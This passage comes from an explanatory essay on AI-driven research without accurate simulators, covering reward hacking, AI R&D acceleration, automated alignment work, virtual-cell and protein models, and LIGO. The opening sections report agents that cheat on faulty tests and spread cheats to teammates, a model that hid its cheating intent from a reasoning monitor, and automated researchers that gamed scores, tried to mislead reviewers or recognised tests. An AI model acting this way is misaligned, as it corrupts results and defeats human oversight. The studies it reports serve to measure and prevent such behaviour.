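Code that needs none of these has no sim-to-real gap in its execution. The gap is between the reward the tests give and the reward a complete check would give, and reward hacking widens it. Agents can edit the test files, tamper with the scoring program, or write code that recognises a test and prints the expected answer.

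Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to measure how this behaviour spreads. Each programming problem contained a faulty test that no correct program could pass. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the test. Agents based on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna broke this rule 7 per cent of the time when working alone.

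Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of each teammate's submissions and whether the system had accepted them.

| What the agent had seen | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty team record | 33% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The 33 per cent depended on one sentence in the team's instructions, which told agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 did in teams once Vaid removed it. Agents may take the system's acceptance of code as permission to cheat. They can also copy a teammate's cheat, which matters here because every correct program fails.

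Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another recent study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

Cheating spread even with a good reviewer. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated. A later audit that reversed an acceptance reduced copying only from 96 to 68 per cent. Warnings from honest agents worked better when they came early. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But after the system had accepted a cheat, 82 per cent cheated despite a warning.

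The habit also carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent, so starting a new conversation removed most of the effect.

Vaid also linked agents in networks of 256. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and none of the work was labelled "accepted". Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds, but only to 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings.

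These rates don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because cheating was the only way to pass any of the problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The models weren't learning during the experiments, and a faulty test could do more lasting damage in training. If a model passes by cheating in one attempt out of a group of eight and fails honestly in the other seven, the group-relative update reinforces only the cheat.

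Penalising cheating during training can backfire. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor checked a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. After extensive training with the monitor's verdict as part of the reward, the model still cheated but hid its intention in its written reasoning. It is safer to remove faulty tests before training and keep some tests where the agent can neither read nor change them.

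### When one trial is a training run

Experiments on language models also run entirely inside computers. A researcher changes how a model learns, trains it, and measures how well it predicts text it hasn't seen. There is no need to wait for physical processes such as growth or cooling, and anyone with the code and enough processors can repeat the experiment, but trials are expensive.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, wanted to use RL to train a model to propose better training methods. Testing one proposal on a small language model with 486 million parameters takes about 45 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). A typical RL run would have 100 updates, each testing 8 proposals for each of 32 research situations. Those 25,600 trials would take about 1.15 million GPU-hours and cost more than $16 million. Even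 with one processor for every trial in an update, 100 rounds of 45 hours would take more than six months, although spreading each trial over several processors would shorten this. Lin and colleagues therefore rewarded most proposals based on a model's predictions and ran only a few of them.

Researchers usually save compute by testing ideas on small models first, so a small run serves as an imperfect simulator of a large one. Epoch AI, a research institute, gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a language model needs. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models, and its benefit was not obvious because memory was not yet a major problem. It became important in much larger models. An AI that learned from small runs would have received a low reward for this idea. Epoch AI also suggests that much of the measured progress in efficiency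 may come from a few changes that help more at larger scale, so small runs may often undervalue the most important ideas.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and AI use. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

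The estimate rests largely on an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement. The index may have the same problem METR had found with SWE-bench, whose scores differed from maintainers' decisions.

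METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that in informal polls, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR considered these polls very weak evidence. Code output is not a much better measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day as before, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the code is as good and concise as before, such an increase would still imply that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

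More code helps only if there is enough computing power to test the ideas in it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula for the pace of software progress:

pace ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is research labour, by people or AI, and C is the computing power for research. If AI makes labour four times as productive and C stays the same, the pace rises by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1. Doubling both L and C also doubles the pace, so a smaller gain in labour is enough if computing power grows too.

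Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers have more ideas to test has a strong reason to buy them more computing power. Allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but this doesn't settle the dispute because Tadepalli's argument concerns all the computing power used for research.

The formula also assumes that extra labour will always partly make up for scarce computing power. With C fixed, a tenfold increase in L multiplies the pace by about 3.5 and a hundredfold increase by about 12.6, so a shortage of computing power slows the loop but never stops it. If labour and computing power could not replace each other at all, then once all the processors were in use, extra ideas would go untested until some became free. Nobody has shown which assumption is closer to the truth for increases this large.

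METR looked for signs of such a limit. In passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it reports no evidence that algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But it changed its view of these limits several times during the assessment and had little confidence in the conclusion. Outsiders can't examine the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could help others go faster. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

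The evidence shows that AI has sped up this research even though trials are expensive. But people still direct the work and the models bring a great deal of knowledge to it, so the evidence doesn't show that an AI system could learn to do the research by trial and error alone.

### Alignment research, inside and outside the metric

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Its experiments use the same computers and can be just as quick, but success is harder to score. A benchmark can count how often a model lies in prepared situations, but that count is only an indirect measure of whether the model will be honest in use.

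Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten problems that have benchmarks, including deception, inventing facts, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken opinion). For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier results, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one processor. It then received a score and tried again.

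The score for each benchmark is the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method closes:

closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that improves from 60 to 80 per cent has closed half the distance to 100 per cent, and so has one that improves from 80 to 90. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. With three benchmarks, the geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three fractions, so a method scores zero if the model fails to improve on even one. A separate check disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

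The agents raised the score on all ten problems. For comparison, 28 human researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On the seven problems for which people submitted ideas, the best agent method beat the best human one, after about six hours of searching on average. The comparison favored the agents because the people could not test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so benefits from luck. Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods.

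The leading method for each problem also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the originals in almost every comparison. This success seems to depend largely on using several different benchmarks, because methods that agents developed against only one did not generalise.

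A method's score on the metric did not always predict how well it would do in simulated conversations. When Chen and colleagues required more original methods for two of the problems, the scores matched or beat those of the ordinary runs. In the simulated conversations, the original method for reducing power-seeking did much better than the ordinary one, but the original method for sycophancy did worse.

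Monitors also found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, agents imitated the format of the benchmarks in their training data or tried to mislead the automated reviewer. None of these attempts became the reported method for any problem, but Chen and colleagues point out that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

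In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not new training methods. The resulting model scored 65 per cent in the simulated conversations, while the released model scored 72 per cent after Anthropic's full alignment training. These figures cover only the ten problems, and the released model's training also had to address many others.

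A model may behave differently when it detects a test, a problem for all such scores that doesn't arise in chess. A study in METR's *Notes* from November 2026 compared 19 tests of alignment with 36 tests of ability and found that recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looks fake. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made larger models more likely to recognise a test, but that doesn't remove any ability to recognise tests that the models already had.

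Other alignment questions, such as how people can supervise a system that knows more than they do, have no benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) proposes giving agents the notes and code from completed research projects and comparing how they continue the work with what the human researchers did. The human work provides a reference where no automatic score exists, but only for questions that people have already worked through. Reliably observing rare failures, or failures that appear only when an agent works for days, also takes many long runs. Chen and colleagues expect that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

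## Biology: why there is no accurate simulator of a living cell

Physicists have known the equations that govern atoms and electrons for about a century, and as far as anyone can tell, living cells obey them. A computer could in principle use these equations to predict what a cell will do, but solving them for a whole cell would take far too much computing, and nobody knows the starting state of a cell in enough detail.

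### From electrons to cells

Quantum mechanics describes all the electrons in a molecule together, because each one affects the others. A water molecule has ten electrons with three coordinates each, so its quantum state depends on 30 coordinates. With only ten grid points per coordinate, a table of that state would have 10³⁰ entries. Chemists have methods that avoid such a table, but the accurate ones usually need too much computing power for molecules with more than a few dozen atoms.

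Density functional theory (DFT) can handle hundreds of atoms because it works with the density of electrons at each point in space, which depends on only three coordinates however many electrons there are. The density determines the molecule's lowest energy, but nobody knows the exact formula for calculating that energy from the density, so chemists use approximate ones.

Force fields treat atoms as balls joined by springs and leave out the electrons. Preset rules determine how the balls attract and repel, and a program moves all the atoms in tiny steps. This method is called molecular dynamics. The largest simulations listed in *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell* have hundreds of millions of atoms and include the membranes of a mitochondrion, but they cover only short periods of a cell's life. Ordinary force fields also can't make or break chemical bonds, which enzymes do constantly.

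| Method | Usual limit | Extra computing if the number of atoms doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate quantum chemistry | Tens of atoms | About 128 times for a standard method |
| Density functional theory | Hundreds | About 8 times |
| Force fields | Millions or more | About twice |

Small errors at any level can matter. At body temperature, an error of one kilocalorie per mole in the binding energy between a drug and a protein changes the predicted binding strength about fivefold. Errors of that size are common with both DFT and force fields.

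Time is an even bigger obstacle than size. One of the smallest bacteria has a few billion atoms, only about ten times as many as the largest simulations. But atoms vibrate so fast that each simulation step can cover only about two femtoseconds (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds). A bacterium that divides every two hours would need 3.6 × 10¹⁸ steps per division. At a thousand steps a second, that would take 114 million years. The atoms can be divided among more processors, but the steps still have to be computed one after another.

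A simulator doesn't always need to track individual atoms. Weather models ignore individual molecules and still produce useful forecasts, because a few quantities such as pressure, temperature and humidity describe the air well, and known equations link them. Nobody has found such a short description of a cell, which contains thousands of kinds of molecules, some in only a few copies.

### Missing measurements

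Biologists can instead write an equation for each chemical reaction. For a simple enzyme, the speed of the reaction is

v = k E S / (K + S)

where E is the amount of enzyme and S is the amount of the molecule it acts on. The constant k is the top speed of one enzyme molecule, and K is the value of S at which the enzyme works at half that speed. Every enzyme adds at least two such constants, and more if other molecules switch it on or off. Nobody has measured many of them, and published values often come from purified enzymes in a test tube, where conditions differ from those in a crowded cell.

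Modellers can adjust the unknown constants until the model matches past experiments. But 100 constants with three plausible values each give about 5 × 10⁴⁷ combinations, and many of these may fit the same data yet predict different results for a new experiment.

Cells with identical genes in the same dish also behave differently, partly because chance matters when a cell has only a few copies of a molecule. A perfect simulator would only need the right probabilities, as with the dice in backgammon, but biologists have to estimate these from many cells. The usual way of counting a cell's RNA molecules destroys the cell, so biologists can't use it to measure the same cell before and after a treatment. In November 2026 Cellular Intelligence, a company that builds AI models of cells, reported that many current methods capture fewer than half of the RNA molecules in a cell. In its study of more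 than 2,000 combinations of models, tasks and noise levels, noisier measurements made the models worse in a predictable way.

Even very simple living things have to be measured case by case. In *Toward Controlling Biology with Language*, Le, Blackiston and colleagues (2026) studied xenobots, which are small moving clusters of frog cells without a nervous system. They gave each xenobot one electrical pulse. None of the 22 moving xenobots given a pulse of 30 seconds or less stopped within ten minutes, while 17 of 19 stopped after pulses longer than 220 seconds. At intermediate lengths, many stopped and many kept going. The researchers could learn from an archive of earlier recordings, but they point out that each new example of an instruction and its outcome requires a laboratory experiment.

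### Whole-cell models of bacteria

A whole-cell model is meant to simulate an entire cell over time. The first was of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a parasitic bacterium with only 525 genes. *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype* describes how the model's developers split the cell into 28 modules, including metabolism, DNA repair and DNA copying. The program solved each module separately for one simulated second at a time. Some of the equations described known mechanisms, while others were only fitted to observations.

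Simulating one division took ten hours on a cluster of 128 processor cores, about as long as the real bacterium takes, but researchers could run many copies at once and inspect any part of the cell. A million divisions would have taken 1.28 billion core-hours, or about $26 million at two cents per core-hour. That is expensive but not impossible, and computers have become faster since, so the model's accuracy matters more than its cost.

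Later work has concentrated on JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that researchers engineered to have as few genes as they could manage while still growing normally. It has 493 genes, of which 452 code for proteins. *Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes in a Minimal Cell* sorted the protein-coding genes by function and found no clear role for 91 of them, about a fifth.

Researchers built a model that follows the cell's chemistry over a full cycle of growth. *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* reports that existing annotations or experiments supported 98 per cent of the reactions in the model's metabolic network, and that the model broadly reproduced experimental results. The model also showed how the cell divides its energy between jobs such as importing nutrients and making proteins. The functions of thirty essential genes were still unknown. Researchers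 later used evolutionary comparisons and predicted protein structures to assign likely functions to all the protein-coding genes, but a modeller can't work out how fast a protein works from its likely function alone.

Models of the cell's physical layout are incomplete in other ways. A 2026 model in *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* packs 7,193 proteins, 554 RNA structures and 34,693 small molecules into a version of JCVI-syn3A. The model is half the real cell's diameter, so it has about an eighth of the volume. It merges groups of atoms into single particles and includes only the small molecules for which suitable force rules already existed. Most structural models of entire cells are of bacteria and similar organisms, according to *Recent Progress in Modeling and Simulation of Biomolecular Crowding and Condensation*. Human cells are thousands of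 times larger and have about 20,000 protein-coding genes.

*Designing minimal genomes using whole-cell models* applied a kind of trial and error to the *M. genitalium* model. Its algorithms repeatedly deleted genes and checked whether the simulated cell could still divide. The search produced genomes smaller than that of any bacterium then grown alone in a laboratory, but the paper qualifies this result with "if biologically correct". As with a robot trained in a simulator, the search can exploit the model's errors. If the model leaves out part of what a gene does, the simulated cell may still divide without that gene even if a real cell could not.

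### Predicting what happens when a gene changes

Developers of learned models try to do without these missing equations by training a neural network to predict a cell's response from earlier experiments. In a common type of experiment, Perturb-seq, biologists turn particular genes up or down, a change they call a perturbation, and then count the RNA molecules in each cell. These counts show gene expression, or how actively the cell is using each gene.

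Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) found that several well-known neural networks did no better than extremely simple formulas at predicting the effects of changing gene activity in cells. Their *Nature Methods* paper, *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models, which had learned from large collections of cells, and two other neural networks. The main dataset came from leukaemia cells in which biologists had increased the activity of 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The networks learned from all the single genes and half of the pairs, then had to predict the effects of the other 62 pairs. The researchers ran the test on five random splits of the pairs.

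One baseline simply added the two separate effects:

predicted expression = y_A + y_B − y_0

Here y_A and y_B are the measured expression after turning up gene A or gene B alone, and y_0 is the expression in untreated cells, all on a logarithmic scale. If gene A doubles the activity of a third gene and gene B quadruples it, the formula predicts an eightfold increase for the pair. The main error measure was the distance between the predicted and measured expression of the 1,000 most active genes. Every neural network had a substantially larger error than this formula, and other error measures gave the same overall result.

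Adding the separate effects of two perturbations can't predict interactions, where the effect of the pair differs from the sum. Drug researchers particularly want to find interactions, and the dataset contained 5,035 of them. No neural network predicted them better than a formula that always predicts no change from untreated cells. For most genes, three of the foundation models made the same prediction whatever the perturbation.

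Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also tested genes whose perturbation the models had never seen, using three more datasets. No neural network consistently beat the average response to the training perturbations. A simple linear model did when it used data from perturbation experiments in a different cell line (a population of cells that laboratories keep growing). Data on the same kind of intervention therefore helped more than learning from a huge number of undisturbed cells. The comparison covered only four datasets, but other groups found much the same. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), a study from the drug company Pfizer, also found that a simple method beat the best neural networks. In *Systema*, which used ten datasets, averages did about as well as three established methods.

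### Why the metric matters

If a treatment changes the expression of 30 genes out of 18,000, a model that predicts no change will be nearly right about the other 17,970, and its predicted expression levels will correlate almost perfectly with the measured ones. *AI Scientists for Building Virtual-Cell Models* (2025) warns that scores over all genes can therefore overstate accuracy, so it also scores predictions on only the genes that changed.

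But any single score can mislead, as the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, discovered in its first Virtual Cell Challenge in 2025. The institute measured about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells after turning down 300 genes, one gene per cell. Teams trained on the results for 150 genes. The results for another 50 were used for a public leaderboard and those for the other 100 for the final test, according to *PRiMeFlow* (2026), which describes a later version of one entry. More than 1,200 teams took part. The baseline scores below are for a prediction of the average response and come from *virtual cell challenge*, an account by lcmchris, a participant.

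| Metric | What it measures | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | Average error over all genes (lower is better) | 0.027 |
| Differential expression score | Whether the model picks the genes that really changed | 0.106 |
| Perturbation discrimination score | Whether each prediction is closer to its own measured result than to the others | 0.514 |

Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that almost every model did worse than the baseline on mean absolute error. The rules gave no extra penalty for this, so the leading teams focused on the other two metrics. They also found that they could often raise the discrimination score by making every predicted change larger.

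A case with two genes shows why. Suppose treatment A changes them by (2, 2) and treatment B by (0, 0.5). A model predicts (0.5, 0.5) for A, which is in the right direction but too weak. The score adds up the differences for each gene.

| Prediction for A | Distance from A's real effect | Distance from B's real effect | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 3 | 0.5 | B |
| Multiplied by 4: (2, 2) | 0 | 3.5 | A |
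| Multiplied by 40: (20, 20) | 36 | 39.5 | A |

The last prediction is ten times too large, but it scores the same as the perfect one. For very large predictions, the metric depends only on whether the predicted direction of each change is right, weighted by the size of the real change. The direction is useful biological information, but a doctor choosing a dose would also need to know the size of the change.

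Some participants looked for shortcuts in the data instead. In *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans*, claudiachu99 describes how one team noticed that the organisers had published the number of surviving cells for each treatment. Harmful treatments leave fewer cells, so this number probably hinted at how many genes had changed, and the team decided to exploit such clues. Reinforcement learning algorithms exploit faulty rewards in the same way. During the contest, Arc added a separate prize based on seven metrics, and the biotechnology company Altos Labs won it.

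### Results from 2026

The second Challenge was closer to what drug researchers need. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that the models had to predict responses in six cell lines, three for the leaderboard and three for the final test, after seeing only untreated cells from each. Arc provided no training set, but teams could use any outside data. Arc scored the models on six metrics.

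The gene-sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.4399. Second place, with 0.3348, went to two independent researchers who had cleaned and combined 222 public datasets. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that the top five teams all started from real experiments in other cell lines and adjusted the results for the new cell line. Even the third-placed drug company Xaira, which had trained a foundation model on more than 37 million cells, combined its predictions with earlier experiments. At least 277 of the 300 test genes had already appeared in public experiments on other cells, so the main difficulty was applying those results to the new cell line.

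Arc's analysis of the leading models on the leaderboard cell lines showed how far they still had to go:

| | Measured | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of one gene's effects in different cell lines | 0.55 | 0.77 to 0.89 |
| Genes that changed significantly per treatment | 22 to 44 | About 500 by Illumina, 122 to 136 by Xaira |

The models had learned responses that many cells share, but not enough about how each kind of cell differs. They also did much worse on a line of brain-tumour cells than on the other two final test lines. A typical treatment changed 102 genes in the brain-tumour cells, compared with 25 and 32 in the other two lines. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said that current models add little to what a researcher could get by looking up the same experiment in another cell line. That is a serious limitation, because researchers often do new experiments to find unusual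 responses.

Scores still depended partly on how a team generated individual cells from its predicted average response. Arc found that this choice alone could change a score by 0.004 points. Third and fourth place were only about 0.002 points apart, so the order of the closest teams is weak evidence of which model captured the biology better. The choice is much less likely to explain Illumina's lead of 0.105 points.

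Google DeepMind reported clearer progress on 1 December. Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, describe a language model trained on more than 564 million cell profiles. It predicts how a response will differ from the average, which leaves out the changes that most treatments cause. Across 32 tests with genes, drugs, immune signals and patients' treatments, it recovered 49 per cent of the achievable signal, which is limited by how closely repeated experiments agree. Predicting the average response recovered 33 per cent, and the best earlier model with similarly broad coverage recovered 31 per cent.

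Google's *CellGemma* announcement describes this as nearly 50 per cent more signal than the average. That ratio is correct, but the absolute gain is 16 percentage points, and about half the achievable signal is still missing. Results varied widely between datasets. On genes held out from the 2025 Challenge data, CellGemma's predictions had a correlation of 0.16 with the measured changes, compared with 0.11 for the average response.

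CellGemma is not accurate enough to replace experiments, but it has helped choose which ones to run. The goal was to make thyroid cancer cells display more of a protein called GPNMB, so that engineered immune cells could find and kill them. The model predicted the effects of 15,000 compounds and of turning down each gene in the genome. Laboratory tests of selected candidates found compounds that raised GPNMB and helped the immune cells kill the cancer cells, although the effects varied between cell lines.

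Whether simple baselines still perform best therefore depends partly on what the model is for. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, notes that foundation models do better on some newer metrics and concludes that "the jury is still out". In *How did we get a regression model to the top of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, the biotechnology company Turbine argues for judging a model by the decision it will support, which seems sensible. A researcher who will test 50 compounds needs good ones near the top of the model's ranking, while someone training an AI system entirely on predicted responses needs those predictions to be accurate in almost every situation the training might reach.

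### Protein structure: success without a simulator

AlphaFold is the hardest case to explain for anyone who thinks AI needs an accurate simulator to make fast progress in a science. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Specialised supercomputers have simulated the folding of some small, fast proteins, but most proteins are too large or fold too slowly to simulate. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many structures about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. At CASP, a contest in which teams predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published, its median score was 92.4 out of 100.

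AlphaFold predicts protein structures without simulating folding. It learned from about 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that began in 1971. Researchers had measured most of them by firing X-rays at protein crystals, and each protein could take months or years. A common estimate puts the average cost at $100,000 per structure, or about $17 billion for the whole collection.

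AlphaFold also used evolutionary records. Related proteins in humans, mice and bacteria often keep the same shape although their amino acids differ. Suppose a positively charged amino acid touches a negatively charged one, and a mutation reverses the first charge. The two will now repel each other, and the protein may stop working unless a second mutation reverses the other charge. So when two positions change together across thousands of species, they are likely to be close together in the folded protein. AlphaFold's network takes these patterns as input and predicts the position of each atom. Training reduced the difference between its predictions and the measured structures.

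This refutes the claim that AI needs an accurate simulator to make rapid progress in a natural science. But it doesn't show that AI can do without experimental results. AlphaFold didn't need to run its own trials because it learned from records of past ones. Laboratories had spent decades determining protein structures, and over billions of years natural selection had removed many proteins that failed.

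A protein's structure is also much easier to predict than a cell's behaviour. Most proteins that biologists can crystallise have a fairly stable shape, and two laboratories that measure it will usually agree. A cell's response depends on its type, its recent history, the dose and when somebody measures it. Human cells have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form about 200 million pairs. Testing every pair on 1,000 cells, roughly the number Arc used per gene, would take 200 billion cells for one cell type at one moment.

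Larger datasets may narrow this gap. Tahoe Therapeutics, Arc and the research organisation Biohub are working on one with more than 120 million cells and 225,000 combinations of drugs and patients' samples. Arc's executive director, Silvana Konermann, said in the announcement that varied, high-quality data of this kind were still scarce. AlphaFold's success is a good reason to collect more, but it doesn't show how much data will be enough.

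### Proteins designed by a general language model

AlphaFold and most of its successors are specialised models. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its general language models could also design proteins by reasoning and writing ordinary computer code. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, researchers could specify in words where a small protein should attach to its target and how many coils or strands it should have.

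On MotifBench, a computer test in which a protein design has to include a given structural feature, 43.7 per cent of the designs from an unreleased OpenAI model met the requirements. RFdiffusion, a well-known specialised model, scored 27.8 per cent, and the released model GPT-6.2 scored slightly lower. But OpenAI's *accelerating life sciences research with retro biosciences*, about an earlier project, says that computer tests of protein models are "often of limited value" because a better score may not mean a more useful protein.

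The company therefore had the protein company Onava make and test some of the designs. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) gives the results:

| Laboratory test | Designs tested | Bound to the target |
|---|---|---|
| New small proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 (10.9%) |
| New sequences for the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibodies) | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| Redesigned fragments of five antibody drugs | 272 | 179 (66%) |

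For the new small proteins, GPT-6.2 designed only the three-dimensional shapes. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test, so the success rate of 35 in 322 (11 per cent) reflects the combined work of all the models. All five targets had at least one success. The original RFdiffusion paper reported 19 per cent, but it used a different procedure, and a direct comparison would need the same targets and the same selection of candidates. The other two tests had a higher success rate, probably largely because they began with antibodies that already bound their targets.

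General models were still poor at predicting how a whole protein folds. HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功* gives average scores on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Scores rose with each generation, from 0.16 for GPT-5.6 to 0.26 for GPT-6.2 and 0.38 for the unreleased model, but the specialised ESMFold2 scored 0.93. A model can evidently help design a protein without being able to predict most proteins' structures from their sequences.

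UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that some scientists suspect the models partly reproduce proteins from their training data. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what biological data it used, so this is hard to rule out. It tested the idea by hiding the sequences of known small binding proteins, giving GPT-6.2 their unpublished structures and asking for new sequences. Of the 123 resulting proteins that bound, 38 shared only 30 to 50 per cent of their amino acids with the original. Simple copying can't explain those 38, although the model may still have relied on related examples.

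### From binding to patients

A protein that binds to its target has passed only an early test. It might attach to a receptor on a cancer cell without blocking the signal that makes the cell grow, or it might activate the receptor. Even if it blocks the signal, the cell may switch to another pathway. A predicted structure of the two molecules together can't show which of these will happen, so researchers have to observe the cell.

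Cells in a dish also have no blood supply, no liver to break the drug down and usually no immune system to attack it. Animals have all of these, but a mouse may break down the drug at a different speed than a person does, and its version of the disease may have a different cause. Human patients differ in their genes, age, diet and the other medicines they take. Some effects, such as longer survival, take years to measure.

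About 90 per cent of the drugs that enter clinical trials fail. Arc attributes this to poor efficacy and unintended side effects. Wang and colleagues add that the mechanism a drug targets often turns out not to change the disease in enough patients. A better cell model, especially one that could represent cells from many patients, could reveal some of these failures earlier, but not those that arise elsewhere in the body.

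Suppose 10 compounds in every 1,000 would help patients, and a test on cells passes 80 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 compounds, it will pass 8 useful ones and 99 useless ones. A perfect simulator of this test would give the same results in less time. Given a million compounds, it would pass about 107,000, and researchers would still have to test those in animals and people to find the 8,000 that work.

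## Experimental physics: known laws, imperfectly known machines

At the Heidelberg Laureate Forum in September 2025, a panel discussed whether reinforcement learning could do for the physical sciences what it had done for Go. One panellist, the particle physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad, gave the example mentioned earlier of a mistake that could melt a beam pipe. She was considering whether a program could learn to adjust the magnets that keep protons on course in CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which a person does while the machine is running. In *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (2025), Harris reports David Silver's answer, which was to apply reinforcement learning where mistakes are small and the learner can use them to avoid big ones.

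Mistakes in a simulator do little harm, but an accurate physical theory isn't enough to build an excellent simulator of an experimental machine. Kyle Cranmer, the panellist who contrasted such machines with Go, also pointed out that particle physics already has theories that predict some quantities to many decimal places. He meant that an AI would struggle to improve on them. These theories describe particles and fields in general, but an operator has to know how one particular machine will respond at a given time.

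### What the equations leave out

The behaviour of LIGO, the American observatory that detects gravitational waves, can depend heavily on a few uncertain numbers. The observatory compares laser light from two arms, each about four kilometres long. The mirrors hang from pendulums, and the laser is powerful enough to push on them and make them swing. The laws behind this are textbook physics, but each mirror absorbs about a millionth of the light and warms up, which changes its curvature. According to the formulas in Buchli, Tracey and colleagues (2025), *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping*, the frequency of one unstable swinging motion falls by about 6 per cent, from 1.86 to 1.74 hertz, if the radius of curvature of both mirrors in an arm grows by 15 metres, which is less than 1 per cent.

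Operators can't simply measure the new value each time, because the temperatures take hours to settle and measuring takes up observing time. Shaking the mirrors harder gives a clearer reading, but shaking them too hard can knock the detector out of operation for 30 to 90 minutes.

Noise and wear cause further errors. The usual bell-shaped distribution for random disturbances misses some of the sudden jolts that real ground vibrations produce. Motors and power supplies also change with age.

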